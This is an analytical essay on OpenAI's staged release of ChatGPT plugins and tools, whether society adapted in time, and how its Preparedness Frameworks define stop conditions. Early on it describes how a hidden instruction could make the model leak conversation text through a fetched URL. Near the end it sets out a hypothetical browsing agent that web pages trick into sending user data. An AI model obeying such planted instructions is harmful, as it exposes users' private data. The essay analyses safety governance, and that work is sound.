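OpenAI also kept the release gradual by limiting what each tool could do, however many people used it. It restricted ChatGPT's browser to GET requests, which fetch pages. Submitting a form usually takes a POST request, so the browser could read a shop's website but couldn't submit an order.

OpenAI wrote that this "reduces (but does not eliminate)" some types of risk. It didn't explain what remained, but one danger arises because a web address can contain text. An attacker who took control of the model through a hidden instruction could have it fetch an address on the attacker's site with part of the user's conversation added to the end. The attacker could then read that text in the site's records, even though the browser had never submitted a form.

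OpenAI placed similar limits on the code interpreter. It cut the code off from the internet, allowed only temporary disk space, and capped the computing power for each session, which lasted no longer than the conversation. OpenAI admitted that the tool would be more useful with internet access, but considered blocking it "the right initial tradeoff". The word "initial" suggests that OpenAI expected to loosen the limit one day. It did relax the limits on both tools in later products, but in 2023 it didn't describe what evidence would justify doing so.

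This kind of limit has an advantage over a waitlist, which reduces the number of people who can come to harm but still gives each of them the full product. A browser that can't submit forms won't place an order by mistake for anyone, even if the model misbehaves in a way nobody predicted. OpenAI could therefore offer it to every subscriber with less worry than if the browser could shop. The drawback is that, however many people use a read-only browser, OpenAI won't learn how a browser that can shop goes wrong.

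Third-party plugins had looser limits, because each one could do whatever its maker's service allowed. OpenAI called them a "safety-first method of connecting our models to the outside world", since the model could use only the functions a company chose to offer. But MIT Sloan advised users to be cautious when signing up for the services behind plugins, because OpenAI did not directly verify them. Users could have up to three plugins in one session, so a hidden instruction in untrusted text brought in by one plugin might trigger an action by another.

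In the first months, browsing, code interpreter and third-party plugins were also separate versions of ChatGPT, which users picked from a menu. The model that read web pages was therefore kept apart from the model that worked on a user's uploaded files. OpenAI never presented this separation as a safety measure, and it may have been only a stage of development. On November 6, OpenAI let subscribers use browsing, data analysis and image generation "all without switching", explaining that users had found the menu "a pain". The change also meant that a hidden instruction on a web page could reach a model that was handling the user's documents, a risk that OpenAI didn't discuss in its announcement.

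### What OpenAI published about plugins

OpenAI's November announcement, *Introducing GPTs* (2023), contains the second direct reference to lessons from plugins. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, with its own instructions and files. It can have "actions", which call outside services much as plugins did. OpenAI wrote that it used insights from the plugin beta to design actions, and that actions gave developers more control over how the model called their services.

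OpenAI didn't explain what the insights were, but the design of custom GPTs offers some clues. Before plugins launched in March, red-teamers found that a plugin could misuse information people sent to it. When a custom GPT used an outside service, the user could choose whether to let it send data there. OpenAI also built new systems for checking GPTs against its rules, added a way for users to report them, and let builders verify their identity. These look like responses to problems with plugins, though OpenAI may have had other reasons, since a store that anyone can add to needs such checks anyway.

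The most specific lesson that reached the public was about demand. In June 2023, when the beta was less than four weeks old, Willison (2023) noted that Altman had said plugins did not yet have product-market fit, meaning that OpenAI had not yet found enough people who wanted them. Altman made the remark in an interview with the company Humanloop. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI later asked for the article about the interview to be taken down.

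OpenAI also gave demand as its reason for ending plugins. By November 2023 it had already written in its documentation that the marketplace for GPTs would "supersede the plugin store", according to a developer who quoted the line in *Are plugins no longer available?*, a thread on the company's forum. From March 19, 2024, users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them, though they could continue existing conversations until April 9, according to another forum thread, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. OpenAI wrote in its notice, which KnowTechie quoted, that it had used feedback on plugins to create GPTs and was closing the beta because of "the adoption of GPTs by both users and builders". It counted a little over 1,000 plugins in the store and hundreds of thousands of GPTs.

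Third-party plugins therefore closed without ever leaving beta. They were the only tools of March 2023 that OpenAI had meant to act in the outside world. OpenAI still let ChatGPT do this through actions, which developers could set up by reusing their plugin manifests. In 2026 OpenAI began retiring custom GPTs in favor of a new kind of plugin that combines instructions, files and connected apps. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives December 11 as the standard retirement date for the Enterprise customers affected.

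A search found no published review of the plugin period covering both 2023 and the closure in 2024. OpenAI's 2022 procedure includes detailed reviews after major releases but doesn't commit the company to publishing them. With GPT-2 in 2019, by contrast, OpenAI reported what it and its partners had found as it released the larger versions, so outsiders who disagreed with the decision to continue had some of the evidence they needed.

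OpenAI's silence about what it learned from plugins is weak evidence that it learned little. Release notes tell customers how to use a product, and few companies use them to explain safety decisions. While prompt injection remained unsolved, a detailed account of which attacks worked on plugins would have helped attackers. Engineers can also build a lesson into a product without writing it up. OpenAI mentioned its output-length finding, an important lesson about propaganda, only in a footnote, and it may have learned as much from plugins.

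But OpenAI had asked the public to accept some risk from plugins partly so that it could learn from them. If it keeps the lessons to itself, people outside the company can't tell whether it widened access in May because the alpha had gone well or because Google had just announced a better chatbot. It could have published some results without helping attackers, such as how many plugins it had rejected, how many incidents it had dealt with, and whether the red team's original attacks still worked after 50 days of testing. In 2022, it had written that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents within the year.

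## Whether gradual release gave society time to adapt

OpenAI kept most of its lessons from plugins to itself, but gradual release could still have helped people outside the company by giving them time. In its February 2023 essay, OpenAI claimed that a gradual transition lets people, policymakers and institutions understand what is happening, try the systems, adapt the economy and write regulation. It said people could also work out together what they wanted from AI while the stakes were still fairly low. In April, it added that everyone affected by the technology should have "a significant say" in how it develops.

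A company can give society time to adapt by showing people a weak system well before a strong one exists, or by waiting between releases. OpenAI did the first, since anyone who tried ChatGPT in December 2022 learned something about where AI was heading, but it left little time between releases. It launched plugins 113 days after ChatGPT, opened them to every paying subscriber 50 days later, and gave developers function calling 32 days after that. Even before plugins came out, Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had "even partially adapted" to ChatGPT or to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which came out in February 2023.

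Although subscribers can get used to a new menu in 50 days, legislators need years to adapt. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT's release, and the law came into force in August 2024.

OpenAI didn't say how to tell whether society had adapted. A fair test is whether the people affected by a release could respond before the next one came, and whether their response had any effect.

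### The estimate that OpenAI cited for plugins

The working paper cited in the plugins announcement was *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and two colleagues (2023). Three of the four worked at OpenAI. The title is a pun meaning that generative pre-trained transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies, like printing or the steam engine.

The researchers used O\*NET, a database that divides 1,016 American occupations into 19,265 tasks. They called a task "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. Raters sorted the tasks into three groups: no such saving, a saving with the model alone, and a saving only with additional software built on top of the model. The researchers and people who had reviewed outputs for OpenAI did one set of ratings, and GPT-4 did another.

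| Share of all tasks exposed | Human ratings | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| With the model alone | 15% | 14% |
| With added software, counting those tasks at half weight | 31% | 35% |
| With added software, counting those tasks in full | 47% | 56% |

The difference is even larger for whole jobs. By the human ratings, 3% of American workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the model alone, and up to 49% did when the raters also counted exposure through other software. The later version in the journal Science, also called *GPTs are GPTs*, shows a similar jump, from 1.8% of jobs to just over 46%.

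These numbers are easy to misread. "Added software" meant anything that somebody could build, including image generators, so plugins were only a small part of it. The raters knew language models well but mostly hadn't done the jobs they rated, and their method gave barbers a fairly high exposure. Exposure includes tasks where AI would help a worker as well as tasks where it would replace one. Human and GPT-4 ratings correlated weakly (0.22) on what the model could speed up by itself, and more strongly (0.65) once software was included.

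Eloundou and colleagues said they were not predicting how fast these changes would happen. OpenAI used their result to predict larger economic effects, but not to set the pace of its own launch. If the estimate is even roughly right, workers and governments would need the most extra time to adapt to tools, which is a reason to release plugins more slowly than an ordinary chatbot.

The paper also contains a reason to worry less. Companies are slow to adopt a general-purpose technology because they have to reorganize their work around it, and the full effects take decades to appear. On this view, slow adoption gives society most of its time to adapt, whatever OpenAI's release schedule. Eloundou and colleagues expected the economic effects to keep growing even if all development of new capabilities stopped. But they also thought models might soon help build the software that makes them useful,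 which would speed up adoption.

Publishing the estimate was itself some help to people who had to plan. Economists outside OpenAI later built on the ratings. For example, Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected impact of generative AI on future productivity growth* classifies 29% of jobs as ones where AI could not take over any of the work.

### How website owners responded

The clearest case of adaptation in 2023 concerns crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and collect their contents. On August 7, 137 days after the plugins launch, OpenAI published instructions for blocking GPTBot, its crawler for training data, by adding a rule to a site's robots.txt file. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, counted almost 125,000 sites with rules for GPTBot that month, 299,000 a month later and 578,000 by November.

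News publishers were among the quickest to adapt. Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers* examined the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries and found that 48% were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. The share was 79% in the United States but only 20% in Mexico and Poland, so adaptation varied widely by country. Some publishers negotiated instead, including the German company Axel Springer, which made a deal that let ChatGPT use its news to answer questions.

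The blocking is good evidence for OpenAI's claim that gradual release gives society time to adapt. It came within weeks, in response to something OpenAI did, and would have been harder without the company's instructions. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 by then, and a block can only stop future collection.

The response also depended on OpenAI continuing to cooperate, because obeying robots.txt is voluntary. When browsing returned in September 2023, ChatGPT's page-fetching program, ChatGPT-User, obeyed the file. On December 9, 2025, OpenAI removed the wording in its crawler documentation that applied robots.txt to ChatGPT-User, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI now says that because users initiate these visits, "robots.txt rules may not apply".

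OpenAI's newer view that user-requested visits need not follow robots.txt can be defended, since asking ChatGPT to read a page is a bit like opening it in a browser, and the file was never meant for human readers. But this was equally true in 2023, when OpenAI's plugins post described ChatGPT-User as acting only on behalf of users and, in the same paragraph, as honoring robots.txt. The AI company Perplexity shares OpenAI's newer view, while Anthropic has all its bots obey the file.

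The change made a practical difference. In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had specifically listed it, according to data from the company TollBit in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. Site owners have started to adapt again. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can now block the bots it recognizes before they reach a site, so its customers no longer have to rely on those bots to follow their rules. Publishers are also still blocking training crawlers. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* that 79% of almost 100 top British and American news sites block at least one.

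Website owners had time to respond, so their case meets the first half of the test. It does less well on the second half because OpenAI could cancel part of their response by editing a web page.

### Forecasts and opinion polls

Websites are a small part of society, and broader evidence is harder to connect to OpenAI. One test is whether people predicted the next systems. The blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. If public releases help people understand AI progress, their forecasts should have improved after that.

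Most forecasts of AI progress were still too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, though only slightly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September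 2026.

Todd included his own wrong forecasts. In August 2025 he had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Other forecasters did better, at least over a shorter period. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right, and forecasts for several other tests were fairly close. The main miss was on a set of cybersecurity tasks, where the median was 20 percentage points too low, and cybersecurity is a bad area in which to be unprepared. So "almost everyone" is a little strong, and the result depends on which forecasters and tests one looks at.

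All these forecasters could use the public models as they came out, and many still expected too little. This counts against the idea that experience with today's system prepares people for the next one. Company leaders, who see models before the public does, did well, and gradual release hadn't closed the gap between their expectations and those of outsiders. But forecasters might have done even worse with no releases to learn from. Todd also notes that most of them correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. If the technology's economic effects arrive slowly, people can misjudge it badly and still have time to adjust.

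Opinion polls measure something different, namely what people think of the pace of AI development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly in the country, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

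The poll asked about AI development in general, so it doesn't measure opinion of OpenAI's releases. Someone can worry about AI without having used ChatGPT. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that a Minnesota truck driver could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. Changing the plugins waitlist would not have addressed that concern. The poll also can't show how people would feel if OpenAI had released its products more slowly, or if other companies had released theirs first.

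It does show that most Americans don't feel they are getting the gradual transition OpenAI described. Some AI companies agree with them about regulation. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that government could catch up, while President Trump opposed one because he feared losing ground to China.

### Whether releases use up the time they are meant to give

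A more basic objection is that launching products makes powerful AI arrive sooner, which gives everyone less time to prepare. Alexander called this "burning timeline". A chatbot may be harmless in itself, but the research and investment behind it bring dangerous systems closer. He pointed to the forecasting site Metaculus, where the expected date of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031. That would leave safety researchers eight years instead of twenty, though he thought the forecasters had probably overreacted.

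OpenAI could answer that moving first lets a careful company stay ahead and slow down later, when it matters. Alexander doubted that the lead was real and thought OpenAI's work had "just moved everyone forward together". Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and small startups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E.

His examples don't quite prove this. Rivals who caught up in a few months had probably started before they saw OpenAI's product, so they may have released theirs anyway. The argument about money is stronger. Since 2020 OpenAI has sold access to its models partly to pay for further research, and revenue on the scale Todd reports gives every competitor a reason to hurry. Staged release does little to reduce this pressure, because a waitlist limits how many people use a product, but rivals and investors can react to the announcement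 on the first day.

By OpenAI's own account, gradual release might not give society enough time to adapt. In the February essay, it named "accelerating an unsafe race" among the downsides that could one day make it change its deployment plans. It also wrote that developers might have to slow down together to give society that time, even if the technical problems didn't require it.

OpenAI's main reply to critics was that releases bring people into the debate. In April 2023, it wrote that iterative deployment had done this more effectively than would have been possible if people had no "firsthand experience with these tools". Some evidence supports this. Eloundou and colleagues noted that earlier versions of the model had been available to developers for some time, but that use "skyrocketed" only after ChatGPT gave it a simple interface. Alexander described a related argument, that an early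 AI might do something frightening while still too weak to do much damage, prompting governments to act years earlier than they otherwise would. He was skeptical of this too.

By 2026 the debate was under way, and most Americans in the AP-NORC poll had an opinion about the pace of AI. OpenAI had also promised them a say, but evidence that they got one is harder to find. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither political party to do a good job on AI.

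Altman's April 2026 principles include "resilience", which he called an expansion of iterative deployment. He wrote that society has to understand and integrate each new level of AI capability, which "requires time", but he also wanted active defenses. He argued that society needs countermeasures that work against any pathogen, because a very capable model might help someone create a new one. He also argued that as models get better at hacking, people should quickly use them to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure.

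This is a better account of adaptation than the one from 2023 because outsiders could check it by counting how many of the security holes found by a new model were fixed before its public release. Altman didn't make fixing them a condition of release or say how much time each new level of capability requires. He did write that OpenAI might at some point have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which would presumably mean letting users do less so that everyone else had time to adapt.

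## What OpenAI said would make it stop

Altman didn't say what would make OpenAI trade empowerment for resilience, and the company has made many statements of this kind since 2023. Most are hard to hold it to, because a company can launch almost anything and still say that it was careful. For outsiders, a stop condition is only useful if it has five elements:

1. An observable trigger, meaning something that a test or a count can detect.
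2. A level at which the trigger counts.
3. An action, such as delaying a launch, cutting a feature or withdrawing the product.
4. A named decision-maker who has to take the action.
5. A public report, so that people outside the company can check whether it kept its word.

This hypothetical rule for the 2023 plugins would pass: if more than 1% of test attacks get ChatGPT to send an email the user didn't ask for, the head of safety shuts off the email plugins and publishes the results within a month. The 1% is arbitrary and the rule might be a bad one, but anyone could tell whether OpenAI had followed it.

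### The texts of early 2023

The plugins announcement has none of the five elements. OpenAI promised wider access as it learned more, but didn't say what findings would lead it to narrow access again.

In the February essay on AGI, OpenAI came a little closer to saying what would make it stop. It wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment "could shift", and that it would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". The downsides it named were helping malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and speeding up an unsafe race. All three already existed to some degree in February 2023, and OpenAI didn't say how much of any of them would be too much.

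In the same essay, OpenAI called public standards "important" for deciding when to stop a training run, when a model is safe to release, and when to pull one from use. That is a good list of the stop conditions an AI company needs, but OpenAI didn't specify any of them. It also wrote that companies like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and promised to say more about this later in the year. The nearest thing to a firm commitment was a reference to OpenAI's Charter, which has a clause about helping other organizations with safety instead of racing them in the last stage of AGI development. That clause depends on how close the field is to AGI, so it doesn't cover a faulty product.

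OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and wrote in its April post on safety that "it may sometimes be necessary to take longer than that". It didn't say what finding would justify a longer wait or who would order one. It then argued that governments and AI companies must make sure that "no one cuts corners to get ahead". This is a fair worry, but it makes OpenAI's willingness to wait sound partly dependent on whether others wait too.

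Even the August 2019 update on GPT-2 had been more specific, because it at least told readers which findings could change OpenAI's plan.

### The "medium" ceiling

OpenAI widened access to tools throughout 2023 but didn't publish its first real stop conditions until December 18, 270 days after it launched plugins and six weeks after it launched custom GPTs.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers only catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm to many people. OpenAI presented the framework as a result of its experience with iterative deployment. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), given to a US Senate forum 12 days earlier, Mądry had also credited iterative deployment with much of the company's understanding. Yet the framework departs from the argument OpenAI had made for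 plugins. In April OpenAI had stressed how much can be missed in a laboratory. For the worst dangers, it now intended to rely on tests before release, and it wanted the science ready before it was first needed.

The tests covered four categories: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would score a model low, medium, high or critical in each, first on a version tuned for misuse without safeguards, then with safeguards in place. It could deploy the model only if the scores with safeguards were medium or below in every category, and could develop it further only if they were all high or below. A forecast that a model would exceed either limit also triggered the rule.

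"Medium" risk in cybersecurity included a model that more than doubled attackers' speed at key tasks. In autonomy, it included a model that could carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a server or completing a freelance job. That is a fair description of an agent, so OpenAI had decided by the end of 2023 that agents of this sort were acceptable to release.

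The limit was also less strict than it looks. OpenAI counted restricting a model to trusted users as a possible safeguard, so a model too dangerous for the public could still go to selected customers. OpenAI included two scenarios, one about a highly persuasive model and one about a model that forecasters expect to reach critical hacking ability within six months. In both, staff propose safeguards, the chief executive approves them, an outside audit confirms that they work (if OpenAI can find qualified auditors), and the project goes ahead. OpenAI called pausing "the last resort (but potentially necessary) option", but neither scenario covers what happens if the safeguards don't work.

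The Preparedness team ran the tests and wrote a monthly report. A Safety Advisory Group, drawn from across the company, weighed the evidence and recommended what to do. The chief executive or a delegate made the decision, and the board of directors could reverse it.

The beta version therefore has four of the five elements. It lacks the public report, since OpenAI promised to show its decisions to its board and staff but not to the public. OpenAI warned that its levels were "speculative", but a model could still plainly fail the rule. In a February 2025 update for the AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) still described the medium ceiling as its current policy. It replaced the rule two months later.

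### "Unacceptable even relative to benefits"

In its March 2025 post on safety and alignment, published between the Paris update and the new framework, OpenAI raised the possibility that a model's risks might one day become "unacceptable even relative to benefits". It didn't define unacceptable, but it did describe how it would respond. It would look for ways to reduce the risks so that people could still have the benefits, and would probably test the model in secure settings as it did so. It might release the model only in constrained environments or only to trusted users. It might also keep the model to itself and release tools or technologies that the model had developed.

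These options are useful, since a limited release is often better than a full release or none. The last one is new since 2023. But every option is a way to continue in another form. OpenAI didn't mention abandoning a model or withdrawing one already in use. For "hard tradeoffs" it referred readers to the Preparedness Framework, which it was about to rewrite.

### High and Critical

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* came out on April 15, 2025. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, choosing to handle it through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. It also split the old autonomy category, keeping self-improvement as a tracked capability and listing the ability to do long tasks without human direction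 as a subject for research.

OpenAI puts a capability on its tracked list only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" now means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

Each tracked capability has two thresholds. High means that the model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. Critical means that it opens up a new route without precedent. The actions differ by category:

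| Capability | At High | At Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | The same |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls only | The same |

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model, and for each test it chooses in advance a score that counts as a warning sign. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper tests. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and how much risk is left. The group can then recommend deployment,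 ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI's list of possible safeguards includes releasing a model to gradually wider groups of users while watching for abuse, so iterative deployment has a small role in the framework too.

The group only advises. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, appoints its members, can reject its recommendations, and can decide without consulting it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The 2025 version gives no duties to the Preparedness team by name and drops the monthly report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that the Financial Times had reported the team's disbanding in July 2026, and that OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

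OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, promised "stronger requirements" for safeguards. They are stronger in one respect, since the Safeguards Report requires more detail than anything in the beta. But the old rule required a model with its safeguards on to score medium or below on a published scale, while the new one requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as judged by OpenAI.

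OpenAI called the old method of repeating the capability tests on the protected model "flawed", presumably because a model that refuses to answer looks harmless until someone finds a way around the refusal. It dropped the low and medium levels because, it said, they had played no part in its work. This is fair as far as the decision goes, since only a high score ever blocked anything, but the lower levels would also have let outsiders see when a model was getting close to the high level.

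The Critical threshold calls for the bluntest action in any of these texts, "halt further development". The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be good enough, which *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, notes OpenAI had not yet done. OpenAI can therefore end the halt by writing a standard that it then meets. It expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. When its model Astra seemed to be approaching it in August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as forthcoming. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was Critical and its safeguards were sufficient for release.

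The Critical definition for self-improvement includes an unusually exact test. A model meets it if progress that took a given time in 2024 takes a fifth as long, and this continues for several months. A developer would know this only after those months had passed. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier but vaguer one, "a superhuman research-scientist agent".

#### When a rival goes first

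The 2025 version also covers the possibility that a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. OpenAI may then lower its safeguards in that area, but only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and finds that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are.

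These are serious conditions, and they make this clause the one place where OpenAI has to tell the public that it is relaxing a rule. Withholding a dangerous ability from careful customers may protect nobody if the ability is already freely available. But requiring safeguards "stronger than the rival's" demands little when the rival has almost none, so the least careful developer has some influence over everyone's standards. OpenAI can also take other companies' releases into account without using the clause. In any ordinary decision about whether safeguards are sufficient, the advisory group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", and OpenAI set no requirement to announce this.

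### A browsing agent that web pages can mislead

Suppose OpenAI builds an agent that reads web pages, fills in forms and buys things. In tests, hidden text on a page often makes it send the user's data to a stranger. The agent is mediocre at hacking, biology and AI research. Would the framework stop OpenAI from releasing it?

The framework might not cover the agent. It applies to a release that has a plausible chance of reaching one of the thresholds and isn't dealt with in an earlier Safeguards Report. OpenAI's examples include significant new features for an existing model and agents that substantially advance what AI can do. The advisory group decides unclear cases.

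If the group includes the agent, the agent takes the tests for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement. These measure what the model can do, not how easily a stranger can take control of it, so a model that is very easy to hijack can still score low on all of them. Since the agent is below each warning score, the group may conclude that it has no High capability and "recommend no further action", and the framework would not stop the release.

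The harm is also too small to qualify. An attacker who drains a few thousand bank accounts ruins a lot of lives, but the losses come nowhere near the threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. The beta version wouldn't have stopped the release either, because an agent like this would probably have rated medium for autonomy and lower for everything else.

But if the same agent is very good at hacking, OpenAI would need safeguards against the model causing severe harm by itself, and it lists "subversion by an adversary" as one way this could happen. A hidden instruction on a web page is a clear example. So the framework covers hijacking only when the hijacked model is already dangerous in some other way.

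OpenAI's most detailed stop conditions don't apply to prompt injection, the best-known new danger of connecting ChatGPT to the web in 2023. OpenAI would reply that the framework is meant to work this way. It writes that its wider "safety stack" deals with many lesser harms, and that it set a high threshold so that the gravest risks would get enough attention. This division is reasonable, and OpenAI can also hold back the agent for any reason, including a bad result from its red team.

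### The statements of 2026

Altman's April 2026 principles contain one sentence about stopping. He expects "periods" in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to make sure that they have solved serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This goes further than OpenAI's 2023 position in two ways. Altman now expects such periods, while the February 2023 essay said only that they could happen. He also says the problems may be "societal", a category the Preparedness Framework leaves out almost completely.

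Altman's sentence still isn't a stop condition, because he didn't say how serious a problem has to be or who would call the pause. It's also unclear what OpenAI would do if the others refused to take part. He did promise to be open about "when, how, and why" the company's principles change, but that is only a promise to report on its principles, not on particular releases.

The following month OpenAI published a companion to the framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. It sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and adds two categories, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also has the plainest rule since the medium ceiling. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

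For each model it accepts, OpenAI also records why the risk is acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning "may no longer hold". These records come close to giving every model a stop condition, and it would be very informative if OpenAI published them in full.

The misled browsing agent comes closer to the threshold for loss of control, which includes a model acting in ways that would count as theft if a person did them. But OpenAI grades loss of control by how autonomous and deceptive a model is. An agent that hands over data because of instructions on a web page is neither, so OpenAI's rules would probably still allow its release.

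Set against the five elements, the main texts compare like this:

| Text | Trigger | Level | Action | Decision-maker | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Planning for AGI and beyond*, February 2023 | Three kinds of harm, with no measure | None | "Change our plans" | None | None |
| Plugins announcement, March 2023 | None | None | None | None | None |
| *Our approach to AI safety*, April 2023 | None | None | Wait longer before release | None | None |
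| Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Tests in four categories | Above medium for release, above high for development | Hold back until the score falls | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | None promised |
| *How we think about safety and alignment*, March 2025 | None | "Unacceptable", not defined | Restrict the model, or release something else | None | None |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Tests in three categories | High and Critical | Add safeguards; at Critical, halt until a standard exists | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | For major releases |
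| *Our principles*, April 2026 | "Serious" problems, not defined | None | Solve them before going further | Nobody named | On changes of principle only |

The last column is weaker than it looks for the 2025 framework, because OpenAI promised to publish test results and its reasons for each major deployment but not for models it decides not to deploy. If the framework led OpenAI to withhold a model, as intended, the public might never hear about it.

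### Who has to prove what

Miles Brundage's complaint about the March 2025 post was that it put the burden of proof on people who want caution.

The post itself gives some grounds for defending OpenAI against the charge that it demands proof from people worried about a risk. It says the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize". The framework OpenAI published the next month adds, in a footnote, that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never happened. In the 2026 companion document, OpenAI reported that it had sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed it. In those cases, OpenAI needed evidence to treat the model as below the threshold.

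But these assurances apply to a short list of dangers, and Brundage's point is much stronger for everything else. OpenAI has to show that its safeguards are good enough only for models above the High threshold. A worried employee would need to prove either that the model is above that threshold or that the danger belongs on the list, which means satisfying all five of OpenAI's criteria. The requirement that a risk be measurable is a problem because researchers often can't measure a new danger well, which is one of the reasons to be careful with it. OpenAI keeps a second list for risks that don't yet meet the criteria, but it mostly commits itself there to further research.

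For the browsing agent, then, the burden of proof falls where Brundage said it does, on the people who want to delay release. They have test results showing that the agent often obeys hidden instructions, but OpenAI has published no level at which those results would be enough to justify a delay.

### What the framework obliges OpenAI to do

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the framework's provisions by strength, using a method from the study of how objects shape what people do with them. The weakest provisions allow an action, stronger ones encourage or request it, and the strongest demand it and leave no way to avoid it. The researchers also compared the framework with a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalog that sorts AI risks into 24 categories.

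Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI demands nothing in any of the 24 categories. It requests some testing in three and some research in another three. In the other 18 it merely allows testing. Those include privacy, fraud, and attacks on AI systems themselves, such as prompt injection. The chief executive decides who sits on the advisory group and how much money the work gets, and may skip the tests or overrule the group's advice. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the public can't rely on the framework to prevent harm.

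Part of this result follows from the definitions. If a demand is something that nobody can get around, no company can make demands of itself on paper. The researchers acknowledge this when they call the framework "nothing more than a PDF file". The same would be true of any voluntary policy, however strict. But a company that publishes a clear rule and then breaks it does face consequences, because journalists and its own staff will notice.

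The claim that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with medium capabilities is also a stretch. It rests on the removal of the word "medium" from the document, but the beta version openly allowed such releases.

The findings about power are better supported. OpenAI says the advisory group cannot "filibuster". The board is the only real check on the chief executive, and Coggins and colleagues point out that its attempt to hold Altman to account in 2023 failed. They add that Altman helps lead the board's safety committee, but they rely on the 2024 announcement of its creation, and he left the committee that September. A board that can reverse a decision is still worth having, but it is impossible to tell from documents whether it would use that power against a profitable launch.

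The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one version of one company's policy and didn't examine how it interacts with the law. That legal question matters more now that OpenAI maintains a separate framework to satisfy regulators in California and Europe.

### Whether fixed rules go out of date

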